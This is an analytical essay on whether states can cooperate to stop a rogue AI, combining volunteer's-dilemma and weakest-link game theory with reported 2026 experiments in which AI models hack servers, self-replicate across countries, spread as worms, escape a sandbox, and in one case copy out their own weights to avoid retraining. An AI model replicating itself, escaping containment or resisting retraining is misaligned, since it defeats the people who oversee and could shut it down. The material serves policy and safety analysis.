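Suppose a countermeasure gives each of n states a benefit b and costs any state that develops it c, with c smaller than b. There are n equilibria, one for each state, in which that state develops the countermeasure and the rest free ride. These are efficient, but identical states have no obvious way to choose among them. In the only symmetric equilibrium, each state randomizes, developing the countermeasure with the same probability as the others.

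In a mixed equilibrium, each state must be indifferent between acting and waiting. Acting yields b − c for certain. Waiting yields b unless all n − 1 others also wait. The two are equal when the chance that all the others wait is c/b, so each state waits with probability (c/b)^(1/(n−1)). The chance that all n wait is then

P(nobody acts) = (c/b)^(n/(n−1))

With c/b = 0.1, the chance that no state attempts a rescue rises from 0.01 for two states to about 0.08 for ten, so adding potential rescuers can make a rescue less likely.

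| States | Weakest-link, c/b = 0.5: compliance needed from each other state | Best-shot, c/b = 0.1: chance that a given state acts | Best-shot, c/b = 0.1: chance that nobody acts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.500 | 0.900 | 0.010 |
| 5 | 0.841 | 0.438 | 0.056 |
| 10 | 0.926 | 0.226 | 0.077 |
| 50 | 0.986 | 0.046 | 0.095 |
| 195 | 0.996 | 0.012 | 0.099 |

The expression (c/b)^(1/(n−1)) appears in both problems because a state's effort matters in the weakest-link task only when all the others comply, and in the best-shot task only when none of them acts.

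Diekmann's volunteer always succeeds, but a research program can fail. In the earlier example, each program finds a countermeasure with probability 0.10. Suppose a program costs a hundredth of what success is worth to the state. It is then worth running as long as the chance that all the others fail is at least 0.10. With up to 22 states, all of them have reason to search, and each addition makes success more likely. From 23 states on, they begin to rely on others to search, and the chance that nobody succeeds rises slowly from 0.09 toward 0.10. With 195 states it is 0.099, whereas it would be practically zero if all of them searched. Because of free riding, adding states beyond 23 slightly lowers the chance of success in this version instead of raising it.

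The chance that nobody acts falls as the stakes rise. In the mixed equilibrium it is always below c/b, so if a countermeasure costs a thousandth of what it is worth to each state, the chance is less than one in a thousand. *Cooperation as a volunteer's dilemma and the strategy of conflict* (2009) likewise argues that somebody is more likely to volunteer when failure would do more damage. But b depends on what a government believes, and a government that considers the AI a nuisance will assign a low value to stopping it.

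High stakes help less in the weakest-link task. With c/b at 0.001 and 195 states, a state has reason to make the effort if there is at least a 0.1 percent chance that all the others comply, but even that chance requires each of them to comply with a probability of 0.965.

Volunteers might also share the cost. *The Volunteer's Dilemma with Cost Synergies* (2025) lets each volunteer's cost fall exponentially as others join, and finds that larger groups can then be more likely to produce the good. If the benefit is 1 and a lone volunteer's cost is 0.1, the chance that nobody acts is about 1 in 8,000 with two players and 1 in a million with ten. If a lone volunteer's cost is 0.5, however, the chance rises from 0.11 with two players to 0.23 with ten. These results rest on a generous assumption about how quickly the cost falls. When a lone volunteer's cost is 0.1, a second volunteer cuts the cost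 to each by 90 percent, to 0.01. If volunteers instead split a fixed cost evenly, larger groups still do worse. Patrols against pirates, one of the paper's examples, may become much cheaper for each navy when several divide the area. It is less clear that a second laboratory would make the search for a countermeasure so much cheaper for the first.

So far the states have chosen without seeing what the others do. If they can watch one another, each must decide how long to wait in the hope that another will act. *Incomplete Information and Timing in the Volunteer's Dilemma* (Weesie, 1994) analyzes this kind of decision. A player who sees that nobody has acted can still act later, which makes complete inaction less likely. But against a rogue AI that is copying itself, a late response may be worth much less than an early one.

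### When states are unequal

Weakest-link tasks are easiest when states are identical, which is also when best-shot tasks are hardest. In Varian's model, the party with the lowest ratio of benefit to cost determines the reliability of a weakest-link system, while the party with the highest ratio makes all the effort in a best-shot system.

As an example, suppose effort x succeeds with probability 1 − exp(−x) and each unit of effort costs 1. A state that values success at v adds effort until the marginal benefit, v × exp(−x), falls to 1. The probability of success is then 1 − 1/v. In the table, the best possible outcome maximizes the states' total benefits minus their total costs.

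| States' values of success | Structure | Success if each state decides for itself | Best possible outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ten states at 10 | Weakest-link (best equilibrium) | 0.90 | 0.90 |
| Ten states at 10 | Best-shot (one state acts) | 0.90 | 0.99 |
| Three states at 20, 10 and 2 | Weakest-link (best equilibrium) | 0.50 | 0.91 |
| Three states at 20, 10 and 2 | Best-shot (the state at 20 acts) | 0.95 | 0.97 |

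In the weakest-link case, equal states that trust one another need no other inducement to do their part. Among unequal states, trust is not enough, because the least interested state prefers a low level of protection even when it is certain the others will do more. Transfers or sanctions could change that state's preference. In the best-shot case, a single highly motivated state comes close to the best outcome without any agreement.

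In a best-shot task, the most motivated state may not be the one that acts. Varian concludes that it always is, because he treats this case as equivalent to one in which efforts add up. But when efforts add up, a motivated state can top up what others have done, whereas in a best-shot task it must make the entire effort itself. Suppose a state that values success at 20 expects a state that values it at 10 to act and to succeed with probability 0.90. Raising that probability to 0.95 would be worth 1 to the first state but take an effort of 3, so it waits, and either state could end up being the one that acts. For the first state to act whatever the other does, it must value success at about 49 or more, roughly five times as much as the other.

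The main reply to the volunteer's dilemma is that real states are very unequal in wealth, computing power and exposure to harm. If one state has enough at stake to act even when others might, or if no other state would find acting worthwhile, it has no reason to wait, and the number of bystanders makes no difference. Adding states can then even help, because a larger group is more likely to include a highly motivated member. The dilemma remains serious when two or three capable states have similar interests, which is also when each has the most plausible reason to expect another to act.

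*Cooperation in an Asymmetric Volunteer's Dilemma Game* (Diekmann 1993) extends the original game to unequal players. In the mixed equilibrium, the less motivated state is oddly the more likely to volunteer, because each state's probability of acting has to keep the other indifferent between acting and waiting. If the cost of acting is a tenth of the benefit for state A and half of it for state B, A acts with probability 0.5 and B with probability 0.9. Diekmann's experimental data appear to contradict this prediction and fit better with the idea that players look for an obvious candidate. But having an obvious candidate did not entirely prevent diffusion of responsibility among unequal players.

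The order of moves also matters. In Varian's weakest-link case, a party that moves first and in public knows that the other will match its effort, up to the level that the less motivated party prefers. This leaves only the best equilibrium, so visible early effort can replace trust. When efforts add up, the first mover can instead free ride by visibly doing nothing and leaving the other to do everything, and reliability is no better than under simultaneous moves. Varian recommends having the party with the lower benefit-cost ratio go first, because the more motivated party will still act.

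Varian also adds an attacker whose effort subtracts from the defender's. If the defender's reward is larger relative to the burden of its effort than the attacker's is, the attacker gives up and the defender does just enough to keep it away. If the attacker has the higher ratio, the defender has to do all it can. A rogue AI that could run many copies with few resources might put states in the second position, where policing that was sufficient one month would not be sufficient the next.

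### Weaker links and better shots

Free riding reappears when the smallest contribution matters most but does not fully determine the outcome. Arce and Sandler (2001), in *Transnational public goods*, study two identical countries that can each contribute 0, 1 or 2 units to such a "weaker-link" good at a cost of 2 per unit. If returns diminish slowly, seven combinations are equilibria, including both countries contributing 2 units, both contributing nothing, and one contributing 2 while the other contributes 1, which Arce and Sandler call "easy riding". If returns diminish faster, then unless the countries randomize, the only equilibria have one country contributing a single unit and the other nothing. Both would be better off if each contributed 2, but each would then gain by cutting back to 1.

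Denying an AI access to computers and deploying a countermeasure were both provisionally classed as weaker-link tasks. A government might therefore reason that securing its own data centers matters little once its neighbors have secured theirs. That reasoning would make no sense if a single refuge for the AI were enough to defeat the whole defense.

In Arce and Sandler's better-shot game, one country contributes 2 units in every equilibrium and the other contributes 1 or none. In both this game and the weaker-link game with fast-diminishing returns, identical countries have no natural way to decide which of them should contribute more. Arce and Sandler call this problem the "curse of symmetry," following the philosopher Brian Skyrms. If the countries in the weaker-link game randomize privately between contributing 0 and 1 unit, a quarter of the time neither contributes, and each gets an average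 payoff of 1.5. If they agree to let a public coin toss choose the contributor, each gets 2.

An institution can do better still by giving each country a private recommendation. Suppose a secretariat picks one of three plans with equal probability: both countries contribute 2 units, the first contributes 2 and the second 1, or the first contributes 1 and the second 2. It tells each country only its own part. A country told to contribute 1 knows that the other has been told to contribute 2, and can't do better by contributing a different amount. A country told to contribute 2 doesn't know whether the other has been told to contribute 1 or 2, so it would do no better by contributing less. Each country gets an average payoff of 3.67, although none of the three plans would be an equilibrium if both countries knew the whole plan.

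The scheme is fragile, since a country told to contribute 2 is only just willing to do so. Arce and Sandler also analyze only identical countries, because unequal ones might misrepresent what they want. Arce and Sandler see leadership as one way to coordinate contributions in practice. They think existing treaties often record what states would have done anyway. The Helsinki Protocol of 1985 required a 30 percent cut in sulfur emissions from 1980 levels, and its signatories had made, on average, two-thirds of that cut before anyone drafted the treaty.

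Cornes and Hartley find that when contributions to a weaker-link good can vary continuously, the game has exactly one equilibrium, whereas a pure weakest-link game has many. But as the good comes closer to a pure weakest link, that single equilibrium does not usually approach the best of the many, so having only one equilibrium does not guarantee a good outcome.

### Experiments

Harrison and Hirshleifer (1989), in *An Experimental Evaluation of Weakest Link/Best Shot Models of Public Goods*, tested the prediction that free riding is least common under a weakest-link rule and most common under a best-shot rule. When one player moved after seeing the other's contribution, the results strongly confirmed the theory. When players chose simultaneously through sealed bids, they made only partial progress toward the ideal outcome.

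Prasnikar and Roth (1992) later ran the sequential best-shot game with players who knew each other's payoffs. First movers learned to contribute nothing, and second movers provided the good, so a sense of fairness did not prevent free riding even when its unequal results were visible. In the same way, a state that could credibly stay out of the search for a countermeasure might leave another state to do the work.

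The best-known weakest-link experiment is reported in *Tacit Coordination Games, Strategic Uncertainty, and Coordination Failure* (van Huyck, Battalio and Beil, 1990). According to *An "Evolutionary" Interpretation of Van Huyck, Battalio, and Beil's Experimental Results* (Crawford, 1991), the participants were undergraduates at Texas A&M University, in groups of 14 to 16. In each round, every student chose an effort from 1 to 7 without talking to the others. A student earned 60 cents, plus 20 cents for each unit of the group's minimum effort, minus 10 cents for each unit of their own effort. Each student therefore earned $1.30 if all chose 7 and 70 cents if all chose 1. A student who chose 7 when somebody else chose 1 earned 10 cents.

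An extra unit of effort thus cost half of what it was worth if everyone matched it, as in the example with c/b = 0.5. At that ratio, a member of a group of 15 gains on average from choosing the higher of two effort levels only if each of the others chooses it with a probability of at least 0.95. The students' first choices varied widely, but by the tenth round 72 percent were choosing the lowest level.

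The experimenters next made effort free. In the first round 84 percent chose 7, and by the fifth round 96 percent did, which suggests that the students understood the game. When the experimenters restored the cost, 84 percent fell to the lowest effort within five rounds, so the period of nearly complete cooperation had not created lasting trust.

When the same students instead played in fixed pairs (one group had three members), with the same payoffs, 90 percent reached the highest effort within seven rounds. Effort varied without a clear trend when the experimenters changed the pairings every round, so small size alone was not enough to produce high effort. In a fixed pair, a student could make a high effort to encourage the partner to follow. This suggests that a few states that deal with each other repeatedly have better prospects than a large group or a series of temporary coalitions.

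Crawford attributes the collapse to strategic uncertainty, meaning doubt about what the other players will do even when everyone knows the rules. To choose 7, a player must see that it is best for all and also believe that everyone else sees this and expects the rest to act on it. *Smart contracts and reaction-function games* (Gudmundsson and Hougaard, 2026) summarizes later work and describes the evidence of coordination failure in such games as overwhelming, with rare exceptions.

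These students could not communicate, but Carlsson, Ek and Lange (2024), in *One bad apple spoils the barrel?*, allowed pledges and varied how much players knew about the effort needed. Students in Vienna played in groups of ten, each with 20 tokens. The first ten tokens cost a contributor €0.10 each and the next ten €0.50 each, and every contributed token returned €0.05 to each member of the group. If the group missed a threshold, every member lost €15. Under the weakest-link rule, each member had to contribute at least the threshold. Under the summation rule, the group's total had to reach ten times the threshold. Some groups knew that the threshold was 15 tokens per person, while others knew only that it lay somewhere in a range.

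| Threshold per person | Weakest-link: average chance of reaching it | Summation: average chance of reaching it |
|---|---|---|
| Known to be 15 | 90% | 60% |
| Between 14 and 16 | 46% | 74% |
| Between 10 and 20 | 15% | 50% |

Large groups can therefore solve a weakest-link problem when everyone knows how much is enough and can say in advance what they will contribute. Pledges mattered a great deal, even though they were not binding. In an earlier round without pledges, only 30 percent of weakest-link groups met the known threshold. When pledges were allowed, 77 percent of players in weakest-link groups contributed exactly what they had promised.

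Uncertainty hardly changed the average contribution, but it increased the number of players who gave very little, and the others could not compensate for them. With the widest range of uncertainty, 5 percent of the players in weakest-link groups contributed nothing. If such players occur independently, a group of ten has a 60 percent chance of including none, and 40 percent of the groups were in fact certain to fail because someone had contributed too little. At the same 5 percent rate, a group of 195 would have about a 1 in 20,000 chance of including no such player.

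Nobody knows how thoroughly a state must search its data centers to find every copy of an AI, and governments may not even know the odds that a given search would be enough. This uncertainty would probably make cooperation harder. In the experiment in *On the provision of public goods with probabilistic and ambiguous thresholds*, groups always provided the good when they knew the threshold of contributions it required. Uncertainty about the threshold usually hurt provision, and it did the most harm when players also didn't know the probabilities of the possible thresholds. This suggests that technical research could improve cooperation by establishing a credible standard for adequate policing, even if the standard made policing no cheaper.

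In theory, uncertainty can sometimes help. McBride (2003) showed that if a public good is valuable enough, greater uncertainty about how many contributors are needed can raise contributions by making each person more likely to be decisive. Carlsson and colleagues found that uncertainty did no significant harm under summation, but in their weakest-link groups the low contributors outweighed any such effect.

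A conditional promise might remedy mistrust. Gudmundsson and Hougaard propose that each player commit in advance to match the lowest contribution among the others. If everyone commits, they can all contribute the maximum without anyone risking being the only one to do so. Their version relies on deposits and code that carries out the promise automatically. States could write the same condition into a treaty, but they would need a way to observe one another's effort, and inspecting foreign data centers is much harder than checking a deposit.

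An experiment also showed that some people facing a volunteer's dilemma want to be the one who helps. In *Let Me, or Let George?* (2017), Bergstrom, Garratt and Leo formed groups of two to eight people and gave everyone but one member $10. Any of the others could give up a small sum so that this member would be paid too, and one donor was enough. Potential donors had 30 seconds to volunteer, without learning whether anybody else had. Some volunteered at the very first moment, though anyone who only wanted the member to be paid would have done better to wait.

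| Cost of helping | Donor's identity | Wanted to be the one who helped | Would not help even as the only possible donor |
|---|---|---|---|
| $1 | Secret | 22% | 21% |
| $1 | Announced | 36% | 17% |
| $4 | Secret | 15% | 40% |
| $4 | Announced | 19% | 42% |

Even at 15 percent, a group of ten potential donors has a 0.80 chance of including at least one eager helper, and that chance rises with the size of the group, contrary to Diekmann's prediction. A government might similarly want the prestige of having stopped a rogue AI, or want to keep a rival from getting it. But the share of eager helpers fell when helping became more expensive, and a national research program would cost far more than $4.

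### From students to governments

The Texas students understood the payoffs, which were the same in large groups and in pairs, but they coordinated well only in fixed pairs. It is reasonable to expect group size and doubt about others to affect coordination among governments too. The percentages do not carry over to governments, because they depend on the payoffs, the number of rounds and the people who took part. Results differ even between similar experiments. The Vienna players largely kept their pledges under summation, whereas in earlier experiments by Barrett and Dannenberg, contributions averaged only about half of what players had promised. Players in the earlier experiments had gone through five practice rounds and may have learned not to trust promises.

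Governments are better placed than students in several respects. They can negotiate for months, employ experts and inspectors, and draw on decades of dealings with one another. They also have far more to lose. In a typical two-hour session in Texas, a student could earn between $5.74 and $35.30, so gambling on the others or giving up on them had no serious consequences. A government that believed its country's survival was at stake would presumably take more care, although it would have to answer to voters, ministries and companies that might not share that belief.

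In other respects, the Texas students had an easier task than states would have against a rogue AI. They learned the group's minimum effort after every round and could adjust, while governments may not discover which of them was lax until the AI has spread. A failed round cost each student at most about a dollar, and another round usually followed. The students also had no opponent looking for the weakest player or trying to make them distrust one another.

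The students in Texas and Vienna were also all able to make the highest effort, whereas a state might want to remove a rogue AI but lack the inspectors, the technical skill or the control over its own territory. Pledges and trust would not give that state the means to remove the AI, so the state would remain a refuge.

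## Can one lax jurisdiction keep a rogue AI alive?

One lax jurisdiction could probably keep a small AI running, but the AI might not need it and might not be able to do much harm from there. In experiments in 2026, AI models broke into deliberately vulnerable computers and installed working AI models on them, in one case moving through four countries. There appears to be no public record of an AI that escaped its developer and then survived a serious attempt to remove it.

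### What a surviving AI needs

A rogue AI needs its weights, suitable computers, electricity, a network connection, and money or a substitute. It must also avoid being removed. The weights are the numbers a model learned in training. Anyone with the weights and enough hardware can run the model.

| Requirement | What one lax state could supply | Where else the AI could get it |
|---|---|---|
| Weights | Storage for a copy | Public download sites, if the developer released the weights |
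| Computers | Whatever its companies, universities and households own | Rented or hijacked machines abroad |
| Power | Enough for a few servers almost anywhere, but for a large data center only in some states | The owners of hijacked machines pay for it |
| Money | Little, unless the government sponsors the AI | Fraud or paid work, though hijacked machines cost nothing |
| Connectivity | A link that other states might cut | Any connected machine |
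| Freedom from removal | A government that does not search, or refuses to act | Machines whose owners never check them |

Some models' weights are already beyond any government's control. The Chinese company Z.ai has published the weights of GLM-5.2, and Axios' *China's new open-source model accelerates AI hacking threat* (2026) reports that attackers can download the model and run it on their own machines. To run elsewhere, a model with secret weights must get them out of its developer's computers or find a way to recreate them.

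Money would be a small obstacle to running a few copies of a rogue AI. Air, Volkov and colleagues (2026), in *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate*, put the rent for a data-center processor at $1–2 an hour, so a copy that fits on one processor would cost about $9,000 to $17,500 a year. A thousand such copies would cost $9 million to $17.5 million a year, which would be much harder to obtain unnoticed.

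Freedom from removal is the only thing a government is specially placed to give a rogue AI. But a lax government that merely lacks the means to remove the AI might accept help from other states.

### From separate skills to working copies

In 2025, Black, Stickland and colleagues introduced RepliBench, a set of 86 tasks that test whether AI models can obtain resources, copy their own weights out, install themselves on new computers and persist there. The five leading models they tested did not pose a credible threat of self-replication, although they succeeded at many of the steps involved. The British government's AI Security Institute found the models good at obtaining computers but weaker at installing themselves on them and staying there.

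RepliBench scored the skills separately, which can make a model look closer to replication than it is. If four steps are independent and a model succeeds at each with probability 0.8, it completes all four with probability 0.41.

Palisade Research, which studies dangerous AI capabilities, tested the whole sequence in May 2026. Air and colleagues told each model to break into a named server and install a working AI model there. They counted a run as a success if the new copy answered requests.

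| Model doing the work | Model it installed | Successes, excluding refusals |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4 (May 2025) | Qwen3.5-122B | 2 of 36 (6%) |
| Claude Opus 4.5 (November 2025) | Qwen3.5-122B | 6 of 37 (16%) |
| Claude Opus 4.6 (February 2026) | Qwen3.5-122B | 29 of 36 (81%) |
| GPT-5 (August 2025) | Qwen3.5-122B | 0 of 47 (0%) |
| GPT-5.4 (March 2026) | Qwen3.5-122B | 12 of 36 (33%) |
| Qwen3.5-122B | Itself | 9 of 47 (19%) |
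| Qwen3.6-27B | Itself | 16 of 48 (33%) |

The 81 percent figure is Claude's success rate at installing Qwen, an open-weight model that anyone can download. Claude could not copy itself because it had no access to its own weights. If it had been acting for itself, the surviving system would have been a weaker model following Claude's instructions. The Qwen models did copy themselves. GPT-5.4 refused in 46 of its 82 runs, and counting those refusals as failures lowers its success rate from 33 to 15 percent.

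In a separate demonstration, Qwen3.6-27B started on a machine in Canada and installed itself on machines in the United States, Finland and India, with each new copy attacking the next machine. The chain ran for 2 hours and 41 minutes without human intervention before the researchers stopped it. According to The Decoder's *AI agents can now hack computers and copy themselves*, Palisade found that crossing a border was no harder for the AI than moving within a region, whereas anyone trying to shut it down would face a "jurisdictional nightmare".

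This demonstration shows that such a chain is possible but not how often one would succeed. In repeated laboratory tests, Qwen3.5-122B succeeded in 19 percent of attempts at the first step, 9 percent at the second and 6 percent at the third. With one attempt at each step, it would complete all three about once in 900 tries. Retries improve the odds considerably. Ten independent attempts at the first step would give it an 88 percent chance of at least one success.

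*AI Agents Enable Adaptive Computer Worms* (Guan, Blanchard and colleagues, 2026) shows the effect of retrying failed attacks. The researchers built a worm, a program that copies itself from one computer to the next, that used an open-weight model to work out a different attack for each machine. They released it 15 times into an isolated network of 33 machines. Only 44 percent of its attempts to take control of a machine succeeded, but copies kept returning to the machines they had failed to take over. After seven days, the worm had installed itself on an average of 20.4 machines per run, or 62 percent of the network.

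The worm's main runs did not fully test whether it could supply its own computing power, because Guan and colleagues ran the model entirely on a shared pool of processors so that they could do several tests at once. In a separate test, the worm tried to install the model on a newly captured machine with a suitable processor and succeeded in 69 percent of 32 attempts.

In October 2026, *AI models may be capable of self-replicating without access to a datacenter* (Zhou and Freeman, 2026), a paper from the AI company Anthropic, extended the concern to much cheaper hardware, including household devices such as smart ovens and Android TV boxes. A small model got an AI running on eight of the nine types of hardware tested. Models with up to 30 billion parameters (the individual numbers in the weights) could complete many of the steps of replication but made mistakes when combining them. GLM-5.2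 and stronger models completed the whole sequence in simplified tests. Zhou and Freeman projected that small models would reach the same level by the end of 2026 if they kept improving at their historical rate.

### Soft targets and skeptics

All three experiments left out much of what would stop an AI in practice. Palisade's servers had one easy flaw each and no defensive software. The researchers also gave the AI the server's name, although they think the main bottleneck outside the laboratory is probably finding suitable machines that are reachable and vulnerable. Every machine in the Toronto network was vulnerable, and none ran software to detect or block an attack. Anthropic removed some security steps from its tests and did not demonstrate replication through commercial data centers, according to The Korea Times' *AI models may soon self-replicate across smart-home devices, Anthropic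 warns* (2026).

In one experiment, Anthropic spread a small model across 15 TV boxes. *Anthropic's self-replicating AI warning and its critics* (The Dispute Index, 2026) reports that critics also say the model in control did not run on the household devices. If a larger model on better hardware directed the work, the boxes alone did not sustain a replicator. Ciaran Martin, a former head of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, saw "more than a hint of vendor exaggeration" in Anthropic's post, according to *Anthropic warns rogue AI could hijack internet, become impossible to shut down* (Geo News, 2026). Jessica Ji of Georgetown University thought the scenario reasonable to consider but cautioned against treating it as a prediction.

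The size of the weights is another obstacle. Qwen3.5-122B's weights take up about 119 gigabytes, and a network operator might notice a transfer that large. Air and colleagues reply that such transfers are routine in companies that work with AI. Jamieson O'Reilly, a security specialist quoted in Futurism's *Be Fruitful and Multiply*, said that malware has copied itself for decades and that the new element is a language model running locally. As far as he knew, nobody had yet seen this outside an experiment.

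The models also copied themselves because researchers told them to. Experts interviewed for Live Science's *AI self-replication hacks 'no longer purely theoretical,' study finds* were more worried about criminals. A worm that obeys a criminal is not a rogue AI as defined here, although it could become one if it stopped obeying. Air and colleagues note that UK AISI saw no spontaneous attempts at self-replication in its evaluations, even as measured capability rose from 5 to 60 percent between 2023 and 2025. But they also cite an experiment in which Claude 3 Opus tried to copy out its own weights in 35 to 80 percent of trials, after training on documents saying its developer would retrain it to comply with harmful requests.

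Given these objections, the measured rates are poor estimates of what would happen on the open internet. The objections are weaker evidence that a haven would be useless to a rogue AI, because a lax state's networks might resemble the test networks, with old software, little monitoring and nobody assigned to respond.

### Breaking out of a test and staying out

An AI can break into an outside system without escaping its developer. *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents*, published by Anthropic in September 2026, describes four incidents in which Claude models broke into real organizations' systems during security tests. Anthropic had told the models they were in a simulation, but a misconfiguration had connected them to the internet. An earlier model, Claude Mythos Preview, escaped from a sandbox, an isolated environment for testing software. Air and colleagues point out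 that this escape involved no transfer of weights and no replication.

An AI that reaches the outside world in this way still does all its reasoning on its developer's computers, so the developer can end the episode by stopping the process once somebody notices. For a lasting escape, the AI must run on computers its developer does not control and replace copies as fast as people remove them. The 2026 incidents therefore bear on preventing release, but they provide little evidence about whether an AI could survive afterwards, with or without a haven.

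### Refuges inside strict states

A worm can run in a country without its government's agreement, because even a careful government can have millions of badly protected machines on its territory. In the Toronto worm design, copies on machines too weak to run the model send their queries to copies on stronger machines, and if one of the stronger machines goes down, others take over its work. Guan and colleagues conclude that disabling part of the network does not stop the worm, because the surviving copies can recapture machines that defenders have cleaned.

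Police have met the same difficulty with ordinary botnets, which are networks of hijacked machines that criminals control. *Lawfare*, a publication on law and security, describes an international police operation against SocGholish, a botnet that spread malware through hijacked websites. The operation took down 106 servers and domains, and Dutch police removed malware from 14,971 sites. *Lawfare* nevertheless compares such takedowns to mowing the lawn, because the criminals rebuild their business.

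The comparison illustrates the difference between containment and eradication. Containment keeps the number of copies low, while eradication removes every copy so that the AI cannot return. A simple model shows when a haven decides which of the two is possible. Let b be the number of new copies that an average copy makes each day in the strict states, and d the share of copies that those states remove each day. Let s be the number of new copies that arrive each day from a haven. The number of copies in the strict states, N, changes each day by

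(b − d) × N + s

If removal is faster than copying, so that d exceeds b, the number settles where this change is zero:

N = s / (d − b)

Suppose b is 0.2, which would double the number of copies in about four days if nobody removed any, consistent with the doubling time of "days" that Zhou and Freeman expect. If the strict states remove 30 percent of their copies a day and 100 more arrive daily from the haven, the number in those states settles at 1,000. Removing 60 percent a day reduces it to 250 but never to zero, so one lax state keeps the AI alive everywhere else. If the haven closes, removing 30 percent a day is enough to reduce 1,000 copies to less than one in about two months.

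If the strict states remove only 10 percent a day, however, the number of copies grows by 10 percent a day even without a haven, from 1,000 to about 17,000 in a month. Closing the haven would not save the strict states, because the AI would be surviving on their own networks.

Ordinary corporate security might be in this second position. Air and colleagues cite a median of 10 days for a company to detect an intrusion. If companies removed the AI as soon as they detected it, they would remove about 7 percent of copies a day, well below the 20 percent in the example. Governments would presumably work faster in an emergency. An AI would also run out of easy targets. The Toronto worm's growth was roughly linear at first and slowed as only difficult machines remained, so the model exaggerates how long growth could continue.

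The weak link may be a network of machines rather than a government. Suppose an AI has spread to 10 million devices, and each copy has a one-in-a-million chance of surviving a worldwide cleanup. On average, ten copies survive, and if the chances are independent, the probability that none does is about 1 in 22,000. That probability is the same whether the devices are in 50 states or 200, unless dividing the same territory among more states makes the cleanup less thorough.

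The independence assumption is pessimistic if one repair can fix every device of the same type. Defenders have stopped earlier worms by patching the flaws they exploited. But a worm that devises its own attacks can look for another flaw. In the Toronto experiment, three machines had flaws that became public only after the model's training ended. Given public information about these flaws, the worm took full control in 41 of 67 attempts.

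### When survival does little harm

A copy that survives with little computing power may be almost harmless. UK AISI says the consequences of autonomous replication could range from a nuisance, like a particularly stubborn spam bot, to costly cyberattacks. Household devices are slow, and an AI worm running on them could take days to complete parts of the replication process, according to The Korea Times. The worm would also face defenders who could run much larger models in data centers.

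Suppose an AI needs 10 units of computing power to cause serious damage, and each lax state can supply 2. The AI could then survive in one lax state, but it would need five to cause serious damage. Containment would be enough in this case, provided states could keep the AI's total below 10 units.

The threshold may fall over time, though. In Palisade's tests, Qwen3.6-27B, which needs one processor, copied itself more often than the earlier Qwen3.5-122B, which needs two. Both results come from a single type of task, but they suggest that hardware which can support only a feeble AI today may support a more capable one later. A surviving copy might also download a newer model and hand its goals over to it. (It is debatable whether that would still be the same AI, but it would hardly matter to the states under attack.)

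The damage a rogue AI can do may depend more on its ability relative to defenders' systems than on its absolute ability. Defenders' systems improve over time, so a copy that did not improve would become less dangerous. A state could reasonably tolerate a weak copy abroad if it expected the defenders' lead to grow, but it would have to be confident that the copy could not catch up.

### How many states have the hardware?

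Advanced AI chips are concentrated in relatively few countries, so most lax jurisdictions could not shelter an AI that needs a large data center. In the earlier example, where each state is lax with probability 0.02, the chance that none of the 195 states is a haven is 0.02. If just 20 of them have enough chips, that chance rises to 0.67. Large data centers are also easier to find than household devices, because they use a lot of electricity and their owners keep track of what runs on them.

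How much the concentration helps depends on the size of the AI.

| Hardware the AI needs | Where it could survive | What a lax state would add |
|---|---|---|
| Household devices | Almost any connected country | Little, if hijacked machines elsewhere are enough |
| One or two data-center processors | Companies, universities and cloud providers in many countries | A safer place to stay, and a base for returning |
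| A large cluster | The few countries that have one | Possibly the difference between survival and removal |

The 2026 evidence is strongest for the middle row. The Toronto worm's model fits on a single processor of a class that manufacturers have shipped in the millions. Air and colleagues estimate that only a small fraction of the servers reachable from the internet have suitable processors, but they expect that fraction to grow. A shortage of chips therefore does not confine an AI of this size to a few countries, though it makes each suitable server more valuable to the AI and worth watching more closely.

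The claim that one lax state can undo everyone else's work is more plausible for the largest models, provided the state has a large cluster. Hijacked household devices are a poor substitute for a cluster because a very large model's processors must exchange a lot of data quickly. A government that ran such a cluster and refused to switch it off would be giving the AI something it could not easily get elsewhere. But perhaps only twenty governments could do this, so the relevant weakest link is the laxest of those states rather than the laxest in the world.

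### An attacker that can choose its target

A rogue AI could deliberately choose a lax state. If ten copies landed in countries at random, the chance that at least one reached a particular state among 195 would be about 5 percent. An AI that could tell which governments never search their data centers could send all ten there. Under the formula (1 − p)ⁿ, the defense fails whenever a haven exists, whether or not the AI finds it, so the formula implicitly assumes the AI has this ability.

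Clark and Konrad (2007), in *Asymmetric Conflict*, analyze a contest in which a defender must hold every front (a weakest-link task) and an attacker needs to win only one (a best-shot task). They find that even if defense is easier than attack at each front, the defender's expected payoff falls to zero when there are enough fronts, and the defender sometimes surrenders without a fight.

A simple version shows why. Suppose each side's chance of winning a front equals its share of the total effort there. If the defender puts in x at each of n fronts and the attacker puts in y, the defender holds all of them with probability

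P = (x / (x + y))ⁿ

Let V be the value of success to the defender and W its value to the attacker. Each side adds effort until another unit brings in exactly what it costs:

V × P × y / (x(x + y)) = 1 for the defender

W × P / (x + y) = 1 for the attacker

Dividing one equation by the other gives the ratio r = x/y = V/W. The defender spends a total of n × V × P / (1 + r) for an expected benefit of V × P, which is worthwhile only if n is no greater than 1 + r. With equal stakes, r is 1, so the defender only breaks even at two fronts. Defending 195 fronts every time would be worthwhile only if success were worth at least 194 times as much to the defender as to the attacker.

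Beyond that limit, the defender defends with probability r/(n − 1) and otherwise gives up. When it does defend, it puts in more effort relative to the attacker than it does within the limit.

| Fronts | Chance of holding all, equal stakes | Chance of holding all, defender's stakes nine times as high |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.50 | 0.90 |
| 2 | 0.25 | 0.81 |
| 5 | 0.08 | 0.59 |
| 10 | 0.04 | 0.35 |
| 50 | 0.007 | 0.07 |
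| 195 | 0.002 | 0.02 |

A ninefold advantage in defensive effectiveness would produce the same figures as ninefold stakes. Up to ten fronts, the last column matches the earlier formula with p = 0.1. Beyond ten, the defender may no longer be willing to fight.

The model underestimates how hard defense would be for states in one respect, because it assumes a single commander who can divide the defense's effort among the fronts. Separate governments would have to trust one another to hold their own fronts. An AI that could copy itself easily would also be a tougher opponent, since making effort easier has the same effect in the model as raising the stakes.

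In other respects the model is too pessimistic about defense. Losing one front need not be fatal to the defenders if the AI needs refuge in several states, or needs a large cluster that few states have. Failed attempts may also expose the AI and help defenders elsewhere, whereas in the model an attacker that fails on one front loses only the effort it used there. The model also ends the contest as soon as one front falls, but states that discovered a haven could then direct all their efforts at it.

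## Can one capable state stop a rogue AI for everyone?

One capable state could probably stop a rogue AI that runs at a few known sites, but probably not one that has spread around the world. Any global action that a state might attempt alone would need many other states to cooperate, or at least hold back. A state working alone has a better chance of helping everyone by discovering a defense that others can copy, though someone must still install it on their computers.

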